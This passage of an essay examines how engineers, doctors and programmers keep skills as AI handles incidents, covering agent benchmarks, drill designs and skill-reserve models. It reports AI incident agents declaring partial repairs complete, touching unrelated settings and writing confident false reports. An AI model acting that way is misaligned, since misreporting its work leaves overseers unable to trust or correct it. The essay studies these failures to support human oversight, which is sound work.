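For programmers, Anthropic points to AI settings meant to teach as well as answer, such as Claude Code's Learning mode and ChatGPT's Study Mode. Shen and Tamkin's trial did not test these settings, though its results suggest they could help. A proper test would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that explains or one that simply writes the code.

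All of these arrangements depend on people not using the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the second pilot, despite a stricter warning. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. A company that wants an AI-free exercise should switch the assistant off rather than ask people not to use it.

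In medicine, working without AI may also harm patients. In Norway, the AI raised detection only among inexperienced endoscopists, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to spend time without it because they fear that trainees will otherwise never learn to search properly. The doctors who most need unaided practice are therefore the ones whose patients benefit most from the AI. Trainees could avoid this conflict by searching recorded colonoscopies without AI and comparing their findings with an expert's. This would teach them to spot growths, but not to steer the camera so that the growths come into view.

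## On-call engineers when AI agents handle the incidents

In the studies of doctors and programmers, AI helped with part of a task and people did the rest. Software companies have begun to give AI the recovery itself, which people used to do when other automation broke. An AI incident agent, like the one that looks after the payment service, investigates and repairs failures in running software. Engineers have to take over less often when these agents are better, and what they need to practise depends on how the agents fail.

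### From alert to repair

Aires (2026), in *Shift-AI*, describes the agent that his team uses at Mercedes-Benz.io, the carmaker's software subsidiary. When an alert arrives, the agent works out which parts of the service have a problem and when it began. It checks recent releases and configuration changes, then searches the logs, the measurements and the records of how requests moved between services. It compares the results with past incidents and with runbooks, which are written instructions for handling known faults. It then writes a report that ranks the possible causes and gives its confidence, the evidence and suggested next steps. Engineers used to do this initial investigation themselves, switching between browser tabs.

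The agent stops there, and people decide what to do about the cause. Aires would next let an agent suggest repairs, then let it make small changes that engineers can easily undo, and give it more freedom only as it earns trust.

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also makes the repair. It forms a theory about the cause, predicts what else it should see if the theory is right, and checks. It repeats this until a theory passes, then makes the change and keeps working until all its health checks pass. It then writes a playbook for that kind of fault and a small program that watches for the fault and brings up the playbook. In tests on 11 applications, this accumulated memory cut repair time for recurring faults by 52%.

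### How well the agents repair things

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 20 broken systems to repair, based on an online shop, a business-management program and a chat service modelled on Slack. An agent had one hour, could read logs and measurements, and could change only certain things. A repair counted only if the service kept working for three minutes under continuing traffic and the fix then survived a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault. The agent also had to leave protected data and unrelated settings alone.

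Ten models made 3,000 attempts. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Astra passed 59% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, and the other eight models between 26% and 44%. Longer reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with the same five settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest.

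The agents took their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of attempts they carried out every step of the reference repair. But 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining or duplicate records from the original fault remained. In nearly all the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something again after fixing it. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts, and in 549 of those they declared the job complete.

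An engineer who takes over from such an agent therefore has to check whether the repairs it reported as complete actually worked. The payment team's AI system fails in a similar way when it counts each restart as a success while the queue grows.

The pass rates probably understate how well agents handle ordinary faults, because Fu and colleagues aimed their tasks at known weaknesses of the leading models. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because 13 of the 20 tasks use the same chat service and each model tried each task only three times per setting.

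Live services also have several problems at once, and engineers aren't given a description of each. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by injecting about 60 faults into a running system over an hour, then adding none for 30 minutes. Every two minutes, the agent received the alerts so far and had 110 seconds to act. For each fault, it scored a third of a point for linking the fault to the right alerts, a third for finding the responsible component, and a third for repairing the fault while it was active.

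The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A program that followed fixed rules and used no AI model came second with 33.5. Some agents made things worse, and with one of them customers suffered 50% more disruption than when nobody did anything.

The low score is limited evidence of how well the best current agents would do. Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a budget of under $8 a run. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the organisers removed it, and about six were active at a time. A human team would probably also have repaired few of them, but none took part. One agent scored 38.9 with five faults and 25.4 with about 60, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

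Fu and colleagues cite a separate benchmark on faults in live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. So for now, engineers still have a large advantage on difficult faults, presumably from years of doing the work.

### What companies report

The most detailed workplace study is *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025). Eight engineers at Amazon Web Services took weekly turns on call for a data-reporting service. Over 17 weeks, an agent commented on each of 232 tickets with a likely cause and recommended steps, typically within 36 seconds, and the engineers decided what to do. In the second half of the study, another agent read each closed ticket, compared the first agent's advice with what the engineers had done, and suggested corrections to the runbooks.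 Both agents used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is much older than the models in Incident-Arena.

D'Antonio and Xie say that the engineers resolved incidents faster, but their weekly figures give little support for this. Tickets from automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first eight weeks and 4.7 days in the next nine. The study had no control group, and they acknowledge that many outside factors affect how long a ticket stays open.

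The researchers did not measure the engineers' skill, but one incident suggests why it still mattered. A rogue internal library that no runbook mentioned caused a failure, and the agent offered advice from a loosely related page. The on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing runbook. The company had drawn its on-call team from the developers who built the service, an advantage that not every on-call engineer will keep.

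Aires describes a similar failure at Mercedes-Benz.io. The agent produced a plausible analysis of one service, but the fault was in another service that the first had recently started to depend on. Nobody had told the agent about the new dependency.

Other companies report that agents handle work engineers used to do. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recalls a message at 10 p.m. that about 44 automatic tests of a new service were not running. He would once have spent an hour on it, but he asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when somebody switched on a new feature that morning. According to Datadog's (2026) announcement of a talk about Riot Games, AI gave junior engineers there knowledge for which they used to page a senior colleague, and the share of incidents they resolved without calling anyone nearly tripled.

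These are promotional accounts of successes, but they show which kinds of practice engineers lose. The missing tests were an ordinary puzzle that an engineer could have solved. At Riot Games, senior engineers presumably get fewer calls, while juniors resolve incidents using knowledge from the AI that they may not learn themselves.

### People left with the hard failures

By the summer of 2026, practitioners were making Bainbridge's argument about their own jobs. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports on a discussion organised by Uptime Labs, which sells simulated incidents for training. The participants expect AI to take the routine failures and leave people the ambiguous ones, which they call the leftover principle. Engineers also join an incident only after the AI has done the early investigation, so they lack the knowledge they would have gained by doing it, but the company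 still holds them responsible for the outcome.

Bird (2026) makes the same case in *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, written for PagerDuty, whose software alerts on-call engineers. He imagines an engineer who wakes at 3:47 a.m. in 2027 to a fault in code that one AI agent wrote and another released. A third agent has already failed to repair it. Engineers used to understand a service because they had written it, and Bird thinks they will stay responsible for services they no longer write.

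Everyone making this argument sells something, from alerting software to training, and none of them measured engineers before and after introducing an agent. But the benchmarks give some independent support for the worry about engineers joining late. In the marathon test, one agent's incident reports rose from about four to more than 35 per two-minute turn as faults accumulated, but it investigated only slightly more. An engineer joining at that point would have to read the reports before she could look at the service. The agents in Incident-Arena often changed settings unrelated to the fault, so she might also have to find and reverse those changes.

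An on-call engineer may not receive an alert. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analysed 22 failures in a personal assistant he runs, built from AI agents and about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the agent expected news, and the agent wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person discovered about 70% of them by looking at the system's output, while the automatic tests still passed. That share is high partly because Wu included only failures that his automatic checks had missed. Engineers still have reason to practise noticing such failures, because a fluent false report is less suspicious than a blank screen.

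Google's reliability engineers conclude instead, in *AI in SRE*, that attempting "to artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive" as AI takes over the lower-level repairs. They want engineers to move from responding to incidents to designing the systems that respond. Aires also sees the job shifting towards deciding what information the agent has and what it may touch.

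Google is right about some skills, since nobody needs to stay quick at restarting a thousand machines by hand. But engineers still need to be able to judge whether a service has really recovered, which was the most common failure of the agents in Incident-Arena. Engineers who design safeguards for an agent also need to know how the service breaks. They could learn some of that by correcting the agent's mistakes, though neither Google nor Aires shows that this is enough.

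### Proposals for drills without the AI

The clearest proposal comes from Great Circle, an incident management consultancy, which suggests a tabletop exercise in which the AI tools are down and engineers have to investigate a fault themselves. It also recommends releasing software by hand at quiet times and arranging the work so that losing an AI tool is an inconvenience rather than a crisis. Bird suggests that teams list which parts of incident response they could still do without their tools, then rehearse the incident they fear most.

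A tabletop exercise could show whether engineers know where to look, but the refresher experiments with the simulated plant suggest that it would do less to help them carry out a repair under time pressure. Releasing software by hand does give them practice at this, at least for one procedure.

In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth proposes leaving people some real incidents that the AI could have handled. She says the FAA mandates more manual flying for the same reason, but outside the simulator the FAA mostly recommends it. Real incidents have an advantage over any staged exercise because nobody has chosen the faults or knows the answers. However, some customers would wait longer for a fix. The payment team could limit the harm by leaving people only daytime incidents that affect few customers, and by letting the AI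 step in after 15 minutes.

No company seems to have published a measured drill with its AI incident agent switched off. Great Circle reports no results from its exercise, and the studies of agents measure the agents' performance rather than the engineers'. Anthropic may have the closest thing to a natural test. Palcuie explains in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that his team uses Claude in incidents, where it is excellent at reading logs but weak at telling causes from coincidences. When Claude goes down, he has to repair it without Claude. His team could compare its repair times in those outages with those in others, though the outages would differ in more than the presence of AI.

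Methods for observing such a drill already exist. Uptime Labs uses "staged world" scenarios, a kind of simulation that researchers developed in the early 1980s to study experts at work, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Uptime Labs* (2025). In the USENIX conference session *Using Staged World Exercises to Practice Effective Incident Response and Analysis Techniques* (2026), participants went through the chat transcripts, videos of the responders and analysts' notes from one such incident, a more complete record than real incidents usually leave.

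According to slides from USENIX (2025), most people who respond to incidents at Datadog are software engineers whose main job is building features, so it is hard for them to find time to practice weekly or even monthly.

### More work than people can take over

Pilots and reactor operators take over a single aircraft or plant. A pilot who switches off the autopilot flies less precisely, but the flight takes no longer, and every other aircraft has its own crew. One software team, however, may look after hundreds of services, and an AI agent can work on many faults at once.

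Suppose the payment company's AI system repairs 40 faults on an average day, and an engineer needs 90 minutes for each. Without the AI system, the repairs would take 60 hours a day, nearly all the working hours of the eight engineers combined. Even with their skills intact, they would have only about half an hour each for other work, and on a day with 45 faults they would fall behind. Aires expects companies to use AI to spread the same teams over more services, which would increase the shortfall in engineers' time.

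AI can also produce more software than people can read. Bun is a program for running JavaScript code, and AI agents under one engineer reportedly ported its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. An engineer reading 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need 134 working days to read that much code once. The Bun engineers already knew the program they were porting, but a team that asks AI for a new service of that size might have nobody who knows how it works when it fails.

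A drill can show the team how large this problem is, but it does not solve it. Engineers can practise deciding which work to drop: stopping all new releases, turning off optional features, and repairing only the faults that stop people paying. They have no reason to use this skill on an ordinary day, when the AI system handles the incidents. If the work that cannot wait is still more than the team can do, the excess needs a fallback other than people.

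### A system that changes between drills

A pilot who learns to fly one Boeing 747 can expect the next to behave the same way. Software changed faster than aircraft even before AI, but engineers made the changes and learned from making them. Li and colleagues built an agent that writes its own repair instructions and fault detectors and saves them alongside the application's code, so an engineer could practise a repair in March and find in June that the agent has replaced the part she repaired.

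Bird notes that every upgrade of the agent changes the ways a service can fail, and that engineers have nothing as good as a flight simulator to practise on. A team might learn from several drills that its agent stops too early, and then find that the next model fails in some other way. In the marathon test, four of the methods made disruption worse with Kimi K2.5 but reduced it with GPT-5.6 Luna.

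Besides drilling on a current copy of the system, engineers can read the agent's recent changes beforehand. Li and colleagues make this possible by storing the agent's instructions as ordinary text that people can read and edit. But engineers learn much less from reading changes than from making them, and a busy agent may make more changes in a quarter than anyone will read. It makes sense to practise skills that stay useful as the system changes, such as tracing one payment from end to end or reversing the latest release.

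### Faults that AI designs

AI is also beginning to design failure experiments. In *AI SRE for Autonomous Emergency Response*, Komodor, which sells AI agents that handle incidents, describes "Chaos Engineering Agents" that cause failures to see how a system degrades. DZone reports that Steadybit, which makes a chaos engineering tool, now lets AI agents look up the results of past experiments. DZone also reports that few companies run chaos experiments on live systems.

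AI models could make drills easier to prepare and less predictable. An organiser needs a new fault each time, and a model can propose dozens from the company's own incident records. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes a system, AI Insights, that already extracts information from past incidents for Google's agents, and the same records could supply drill scenarios for engineers. Tian and colleagues set a useful standard for checking faults. They added each of the 700 faults in their catalogue only after injecting it, seeing the intended failure and confirming that the system recovered. Some are plausible code changes that pass all the automatic tests, like many real faults.

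The AI that designs the faults and the AI that repairs them may have the same blind spots. A kind of failure that both miss will not appear in the drills, and the incident agent will probably be unable to repair it when it happens, so people will have to. The team can reduce this risk by using a different model to design the faults and by taking some faults from other companies' published outages. Somebody should also check that the incident agent cannot look up the planned experiments, or its test results will be worthless.

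### A half-day drill for eight engineers

The payment team could combine these ideas in a four-hour drill each quarter. An engineer from another team organises it, so that none of the eight knows what will break. She uses full, current copies of the payment system with simulated customers. A live exercise would be more realistic, but a mistake could charge real people twice. The AI system keeps looking after the real service, another team takes its alerts, and the drill stops if a real emergency occurs.

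| Time | What the engineers do | What the organiser does |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Each repairs a separate copy alone | Enters a wrong setting that blocks payments to one bank |
| 0:30–0:45 | Form two groups of four | Prepares the next fault and starts it before alerting anyone |
| 0:45–2:15 | Each group repairs its own copy | Releases a faulty code change and adds the AI system's supposed repairs |
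| 2:15–2:30 | Take a break | Prepares two healthy copies |
| 2:30–3:20 | Each group watches a copy that shows no alerts | Breaks one copy silently and leaves the other alone |
| 3:20–4:00 | Go through the recordings and times | Reveals the faults |

The solo repair comes first so that it measures what each engineer can do without a warm-up. It also prepares the engineers for the group exercise, as the solo missions apparently did in the oil-rig game.

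In the main exercise, a code change that passes every test makes each payment hold its database connection too long. Connections run out and payments pile up. The organiser lets the fault run for 15 minutes before the groups start, and in that time she imitates what an AI agent might do. She restarts the database, raises the connection limit too far, and writes a report in the AI system's name, blaming the database and declaring it recovered. The groups have to discover that the report is wrong, undo the harmful setting, reverse the code change and clear the queue without charging anyone twice.

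For the last exercise, the organiser breaks the program that compares the company's payments with the bank's records, so that it skips some payments but still reports success. One group gets a working copy, so the exercise also shows whether engineers raise false alarms when they expect trouble.

She blocks the AI incident agent, all chat and coding assistants, and every AI-written summary except the planted report. She does this instead of asking engineers not to use them, because some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI when asked not to. Engineers keep their logs, graphs, release history and human-written runbooks.

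She records four things:

- The time until somebody says that something is wrong, and what they say.
- The time until the engineers name the correct cause.
- The time until payments are normal for three minutes under continuing traffic, and whether the repair survives a restart.
- Any harm the engineers cause, such as duplicate charges or unrelated changes.

Incident-Arena defines what counts as a successful repair, so the AI system can be tested on fresh copies of the same faults and scored in the same way. If people repair a fault that the AI system does not, that suggests the skill they used is worth keeping.

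Four drills a year would take 16 hours of each engineer's time, much less than a reactor operator spends in training. Each engineer would get only four solo scores a year, on faults of different difficulty, so one low score would be weak evidence of lost skill. To allow for difficulty, the organiser could reuse a solo fault after a year with the details changed, or give the same fault to engineers on a team that still makes its own repairs. If the payment team fell further behind that team each year, lost skill would be the most likely explanation.

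The drill prepares engineers reasonably well for joining an incident late and for being misled by the agent. It prepares them for a changing system only on the day, because the AI system starts changing the service again as soon as the drill ends. It doesn't fix the mismatch in volume, since eight engineers face three faults in a morning while the AI system handles 40 a day. The organiser still has to think of every fault, even with help from AI. The engineers also know from the calendar that something will probably break, a warning they wouldn't get before a real incident at 3:47 a.m.

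## Calculating how much unaided practice to keep

Four half-day drills a year take 16 hours of each payment engineer's time, but nothing in their design shows whether that is enough. Gan and Gan start with the share of errors that people must still catch when an automated checker fails, then calculate how much skill the organization needs beforehand. Their model covers detecting errors but not repairing them, so it applies to only one part of recovery skill.

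### Why a better checker leaves less skill

Suppose the payment company's AI system also checks every change to the payment software before release, and engineers review the changes too. The engineers have three sources of evidence about a faulty change: signs anyone could see (such as a failed test), the AI checker's findings, and their own skill. Gan and Gan assume that these add up, and that each extra piece of evidence usually helps less than the one before.

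The engineers' skill next month is the skill they retain from this month plus what they gain from new practice and training. Practice costs money because engineers who check changes by hand are slower than the AI. The company chooses the amount of practice that minimizes the combined cost of practice and missed errors.

Now the company installs a better checker. It catches most of the errors that skilled engineers would have caught, so an hour of practice prevents fewer losses but costs the same. The company cuts practice, and skill fades. The managers in the model foresee this, but cutting practice is still cheaper on average. In the main example, the company pays for all the harm that errors cause, so the managers are not shifting the losses to customers.

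Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checker. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and people lose 15% of their skill in each period. These values are illustrative, and the results below come from the simulation, not from measurements in any workplace.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
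|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would catch 12.6% of errors in this simulation, so the staff with the best checker are not much better than untrained people when it first fails. They recover quickly because the organization starts retraining at once and the training takes effect in the next period. A company that needs months to train an engineer would take longer to recover.

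The best checker is still worth having. Over a long period that includes failures, the organization using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. During failures, however, the organization with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other. A manager who looked only at the overall error rate would see the improvement but not the worse performance during failures.

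A company could instead set a minimum standard, for example that its staff must always be able to catch half the errors without the checker. In the simulation, this adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because organizations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker it adds about 15%, but the total cost is still only about two-thirds of the total with the intermediate checker. A minimum standard also avoids having to estimate how often the checker will fail, which a company can seldom learn from its own history if failures are rare.

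Companies that bear only part of the harm have less reason to practise. With the intermediate checker, a company that pays for 30% of the damage catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. Insurers might strengthen the incentive. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that preserving skill pays better when the insurer inspects training logs and drills than when it prices the policy without inspecting them.

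All this assumes the checker replaces skill, but some tools make skill more valuable. If engineers need expertise to interpret the checker's findings, a better checker could be a reason to train them more. Gan and Gan propose finding out which is the case by giving a checking tool to teams in random order, then regularly testing every team with the tool switched off.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

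Retraining staff after the checker fails cannot help with decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose the required skill level is 1, people lose 10% of their skill in each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. If staff start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training takes effect. To stay at or above 1 until then, they need to start at about 1.372, which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and then 1.

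In general:

starting level = required level ÷ q^(L−1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. In the example, 1 ÷ 0.9³ is 1.372.

For a second example, suppose the payment company wants its engineers to catch at least half of all faulty changes without the checker, while wrongly rejecting 5% of sound ones. This requires a skill level of 2.46 on Gan and Gan's scale. The engineers lose 15% of their skill a month, and training takes six months to help, so they need to start at 2.46 ÷ 0.85⁵, or about 5.5, which is enough to catch 78% of faulty changes. If the company cut that training time to three months, they could start by catching 60%, so faster training can partly replace constant practice.

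Training already under way also reduces the reserve. In the first example, if a trainee were due to qualify two periods into the failure and add 0.2 to the skill level, the staff could start at 1.125 instead of 1.372. The formula also assumes that people learn nothing from checking by hand during the failure. If they do learn, they need less skill at the start.

Training time is the hardest number to choose. Engineers who once repaired the payment system may relearn quickly, as the oil-rig players did. If training takes effect by the next period, L is 1 and the company needs no extra reserve. Engineers who joined after the AI system took over may need months, so the reserve depends heavily on how many staff ever learned the work.

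### Which engineers to keep in practice

Gan and Gan treat an organization's skill as a single quantity, but a manager has to decide which people get the practice. Singh and colleagues model this choice over two periods. They assume every worker is less productive than the AI when it works. Involving a worker more lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails.

If workers cannot leave, the employer involves the least skilled most. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn faster the further they are below the AI's level, and that wages rise more steeply at higher levels of skill, so skill is cheapest to build in the least skilled workers. The employer raises these workers' skill until they can take over, and lets more capable workers' skills decline.

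The pattern can reverse if workers can move between two employers who pay the same market wage. Workers then prefer the job that builds more skill, so employers compete for them by offering practice. The most skilled workers below the AI's level may get the most practice, because extra skill is worth most to them on the job market and involving them reduces output least. But if workers pay little attention to how much skill a job builds, employers offer no more practice than they would if workers could not leave, and usually less, because a rival may hire the people they trained. In one example with two identical employers, one involves its workers fully in the first period and the other does not involve them at all. The second earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it benefits from skill that workers built at the first.

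The model also quantifies Bainbridge's irony. With the learning and forgetting rates that Singh and colleagues use in their main illustration, a worker must take part in 57% of the work to keep the same skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time, because rarer failures give less practice. Yet an employer whose workers cannot leave has less reason to involve them as failures become rarer.

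Singh and colleagues' model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and one assumption looks wrong. In the model, workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill without any practice, but Casner's pilots had thousands of flying hours and still struggled to navigate without the computer. The model also treats each worker separately, whereas an on-call engineer working alone at night may need to wake a colleague who knows more. The payment company would do better to keep every engineer able to stabilise the service, and give two or three of them extra practice at difficult faults.

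### Measuring skill with planted errors

To use the reserve formula, a company needs the required skill level, the rate of loss and the training time. It should start measuring these early. In the model of AI adoption in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), people who stop using AI are worse off because they have lost skill, and more so the longer they have used it.

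Real errors may be too rare to test people on, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in cases that experts have otherwise verified. The payment company could take 200 old software changes, add a fault to half of them, and ask engineers to accept or reject each one with the AI checker switched off. The company would need to count false alarms as well as misses, because an engineer who rejected every change would catch every fault.

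The two results combine into a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which psychologists use to measure how well people tell good cases from bad ones, separately from how readily they say "bad". It is the difference between the two percentages after each is converted to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For an engineer who catches 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, the positions are 0 and −1.645, so her d′ is 1.645. Gan and Gan square this to get 2.71, then subtract 0.25, the score of people without training for the task in their simulation, which gives the 2.46 in the second example. To catch 90% of errors with the same false-alarm rate, she would need a score of 8.31, more than three times as high.

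The company can then repeat the test with the checker on. The rise in the squared score shows how much the checker adds for these engineers, and scoring the checker alone on the same cases shows how much it could add. If the engineers gain less than that, they may be deferring to the checker, or they and the checker may be relying on the same evidence. Regularly testing the checker on new cases can also reveal whether it has got worse without anyone noticing.

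To find the rate of loss, the company retests the same people on new cases after a period with little practice. If their level falls from 2.46 to 1.78 in two months, they have kept 72% of it, which is about 85% a month. This rate is more useful than one from the refresher experiments, where people learned other tasks. Training records show how long recruits took to become competent, which gives a cautious estimate of the training time.

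The main difficulty is testing enough cases to measure the loss of skill. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the squared score has a standard error of about 0.8, while the loss in a single month in this example is only 0.37. After six months without practice, the expected loss is about 1.5, still less than twice the standard error of one test. Adding sound cases helps, because at a low false-alarm rate they account for most of the uncertainty. At ten minutes a case, 200 cases take 33 hours. Eight engineers could share the work in about four hours each, but the result would then describe the team, not any one engineer. The quarterly drill provides practice, but its three faults are too few to estimate the numbers in the formula.

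*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, and the company could copy its design. Each paper comes in four versions. One has no planted errors and is used to measure false alarms. The other three each contain four errors, one of each type, and across these versions each type appears once as subtle, once as clear and once as blatant. Keeping the number of errors low makes each version more like a real paper. Like a drill, the benchmark covers only faults that somebody thought of.

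Such tests could also help regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to understand the systems' limits and interpret their output correctly. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking this. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether the overseers have had training and whether there is a stop button, or can test whether the overseers catch faulty output while monitoring the system. A checklist is presumably cheaper, but an organization whose staff catch 21.5% of errors could pass it. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor operators' rules to such staff and setting the minimum amount of practice by the detection target rather than by hours.

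### How little planted tests may teach

Testing a skill may not improve it. Many employers test staff during daily work by sending simulated phishing, which is email that imitates fraudulent messages and tempts people to click a link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each employee received one simulated email a month for eight months. Four groups saw training material if they clicked the link, while a control group saw only an error page.

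The trained groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall sharply even without training. The payment team's drills could mislead in the same way, so they need a comparison team.

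Ho and colleagues found two reasons why the training did so little. Only people who clicked received any, and about 10% clicked in a typical month, although 56% of employees did so at least once during the trial. Most people who received the training ignored it. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24%. Employees who completed an interactive session, with questions to answer, were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who were shown one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, though those who completed a static page of advice showed no such benefit.

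Recognising a fraudulent email takes a moment, while diagnosing a payment fault can take an hour, so engineers might learn more from a planted fault than hospital staff did from a planted email. But if the company plants false AI reports in ordinary work and notifies only the engineers who miss them, most engineers will learn nothing that month. It would be better to show the planted report to everyone afterwards, including those who caught it, and have them work through the evidence.

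### Fallbacks that need less human skill

An organization can also reduce the skill it needs, for example by adding a second automated system that still works when the first fails. Suppose the payment company adds a backup as good as the weakest checker in the simulation, and the backup's evidence is independent of the engineers'. The skill the engineers need to catch half the errors then falls from 2.46 to about 0.2.

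Real systems are only partly independent. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93, so a second system can find many errors that the first one misses. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when several systems check the same work. The payment company might choose a backup that works differently, such as a simple program that compares payments with the bank's records.

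Another option is to accept more false alarms during a failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the best checker fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors if they wrongly reject 5% of sound cases. If they wrongly reject 20%, they catch 50.6%, which meets the minimum standard without extra practice. At a company with 100 sound changes a week, engineers would hold back 20 instead of five. The company can plan this in advance and tell its engineers when to become stricter.

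The company can also delay decisions until the checker is back or an outside expert arrives. This works well for new releases, which can often wait a day, but not for a fault that is already affecting customers. As a last resort, the company can suspend the service. Stopping all payments prevents duplicate charges without anyone having to find the cause, but customers cannot pay until the service restarts. Restarting it also takes skill, as Facebook's 2021 outage showed.

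Delaying, suspending and becoming stricter help only once somebody knows the checker has failed. An engineer who trusted the payment AI system's reports of successful restarts would have had no reason to do any of these. The company therefore still needs an independent alarm, or people practised enough to doubt the reports.
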